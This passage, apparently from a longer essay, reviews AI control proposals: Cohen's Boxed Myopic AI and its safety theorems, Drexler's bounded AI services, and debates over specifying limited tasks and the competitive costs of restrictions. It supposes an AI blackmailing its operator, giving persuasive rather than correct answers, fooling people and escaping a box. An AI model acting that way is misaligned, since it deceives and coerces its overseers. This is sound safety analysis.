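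Cohen and colleagues addressed this by making the AI favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. If a hypothesis needs ℓ units, its initial probability is proportional to

β^ℓ, with 0 < β < 1

A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. If it needs ten extra units, β = 0.5 makes it about a thousand times less probable at the start, and β = 0.1 makes it ten billion times less probable. They call a hypothesis benign if it does not make the reward depend on outside events that the AI caused during the episode. Their safety theorem states that, as β approaches 0,

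P(from some episode onward, the AI always plans with a benign hypothesis) → 1

According to a second theorem, the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor and needs the mentor less and less. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from them. A stricter memory penalty may delay these results, because it lowers the starting probability of the true hypothesis, which needs memory too.

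The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The true world and the mentor's true way of acting are among the hypotheses the AI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Cohen and colleagues offered some indirect evidence for the second. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those built for larger environments used more memory. The safety theorem applies only in the limit, but they argued informally that the AI would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans.

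Even a BoMAI that worked perfectly would try to produce answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues thought people could safely fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking the AI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. They took more seriously the risk of blackmail, in which the AI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator rewarded it. But the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

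BoMAI has no incentive either to cause or to avoid effects on the outside world. If it suggests a cancer treatment, any harm from the treatment comes after the episode ends and doesn't reduce its reward. To get a pivotal act from BoMAI, people would have to judge its proposals and carry them out, so much of the danger would depend on how well they could spot a bad one.

### General ability without a general agent

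Drexler (2019) proposed a quite different combination of limits in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get the benefits of general intelligence without a single AGI agent, because a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could do the same work. If people needed a new ability, other services would develop a system to provide it.

He argues that broad knowledge does not by itself lead to broad goals, and his main example is translation. A translation system could learn a great deal about psychology, history and engineering because this improves its translations, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Training it for both quality and efficiency should discourage it from using computation for anything else.

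Drexler also separated the systems that do the work from the systems that develop them. A translation system doesn't need the ability to redesign itself. Developers can improve it separately, using experience from many copies, and test the new version before release. AI could still improve rapidly, because services would automate more and more of AI research. People could leave most basic research to the machines and concentrate on applications, where human guidance is needed to make products customers want.

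The table compares the two designs with the limits Yudkowsky proposed.

| Property | Boxed Myopic AI | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms | Exact learning rule, but the AI finds its own model of the world | Individual parts may be opaque |
| No self-modification | Assumed, as part of an untampered computer | Yes for finished services, which separate systems upgrade |
| Whitelisted actions | Yes, text for the operator only | Partly, through each service's bounded task |
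| Bounded knowledge | No | No, broad knowledge is an advantage |
| Behaviorism | No | No, models of human approval help to guide the services |
| Transparency | The operator reads the answers but not the reasoning | Developers control and observe what passes between parts |
| Bounded goal | Yes in time, but the AI maximises within each episode | Yes |

Both designs are meant to make the AI's knowledge of people harmless by narrowing the AI's goals. Neither limits that knowledge, although Yudkowsky considered it especially dangerous.

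If Drexler is right, a ban on self-modifying agents would sacrifice almost nothing, because a collection of stable agents could provide every important service that self-modifying ones could. The evidence on this is mixed. The self-modifying *Hyperagents* system did not significantly outperform one that people had adapted by hand, but companies now sell coding agents that can run almost any program, and it is hard to say where such an agent's task ends. Drexler also warned that services could help people build dangerous AGI agents and could empower bad actors, and that researchers still needed to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

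### Is a bounded task easier to specify than human values?

All these designs assume that people can describe a limited task more easily than everything they care about. A critic in a LessWrong discussion argued that the reverse may be true. The full order behind "put a strawberry on a plate" is to do so without *undesirable* side effects, and defining "undesirable" involves much of the complexity of human values. By contrast, "what this agent wants" may have a short mathematical definition that applies to any agent, which an AI could use to work out human values for itself.

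Yudkowsky replied that applying such a definition to people would be far harder than training an AI to be corrigible. The AI would have to learn what people want in situations they have never faced, from evidence collected while it was still weak. It also couldn't check its conclusions against people's reactions, because a powerful AI can fool people or take them apart. The critic answered that the AI should study people as they were before anyone switched it on, since nothing it did later could change those facts.

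Another participant conceded that the task might be harder in principle, but thought it was the only realistic choice under time pressure. Developers might have a year or two between learning how to build AGI and someone else causing a disaster with it. They could not expect to get all of human values right in that time, and an AI with nearly correct values might be worse than a nearly correct limited AI.

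The harm from "nearly correct" estimates of value depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI chooses the plan it rates highest, and the best plan available is worth 10. If all its estimates are within 5% of the truth, the plan it picks is worth at least 9. But if it is right about 95% of plans and mistakes a few terrible ones for the best, it picks a terrible one. A commenter who made this distinction added that low impact and corrigibility also depend on human values, because designers have to say which changes to the world matter.

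The defender of limited tasks suggested that the AI would need less of this information if its thoughts were restricted to a whitelist, such as only structures smaller than 10 micrometres or only the contents of a box of about five cubic feet. A critic pointed out that an AI building tiny machines in a box could still release enormous amounts of heat into its surroundings. The defender replied that people could put the box in Antarctica, use an AI only slightly more capable than humans, and watch for waste products. An accidental by-product is easier to guard against than an effect that an AI has designed to escape notice. But the defender did not know what research would lead to such control over an AI's thoughts, so this approach replaces the problem of describing values with the problem of building a reliable epistemic exclusion.

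### Who would accept the loss of capability?

Christiano thought that the need for human instructions could turn a system that might be good enough into one "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". Yudkowsky, comparing a Task AGI with a sovereign, saw no reason why the Task AGI would need more computing power. But the competitors who matter commercially to a careful developer may be building a third kind of system, with fewer limits and less concern for safety.

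Some limits require giving up much more than others. O'Brien and colleagues gave up very little by filtering training data, and Shi and colleagues' permission system left an agent about as useful as before. A company can adopt measures like these without falling far behind its competitors, and they protect its customers from problems that already occur. Behaviorism could make an AI worse at understanding instructions, and close human review could take away most of its speed. These two limits mainly protect against a kind of system that does not yet exist when the company has to decide whether to adopt them.

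Developers might still accept the disadvantages of these limits in three situations. A developer with a long lead could accept being slower, as Yudkowsky hoped for KANSI. A developer that agreed with Drexler that customers want particular services, and that good oversight makes those services better, would expect to lose little. Competitors could also all accept the same limits at once, but Christiano expected this only if the whole world became convinced that its situation was dire.

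It is unclear what evidence would convince developers to accept such limits. BoMAI's theorems describe a program that nobody can run. Tests on existing systems can measure how much a limit reduces performance, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would hold in a system able to look for ways around it. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he was nervous about whether their disagreement could be tested before the "mission-critical stage". If it can't be tested by then, a developer would have to decide whether to give up half its system's speed based on arguments and results from weaker systems, and a competitor with the same evidence could refuse to do so.
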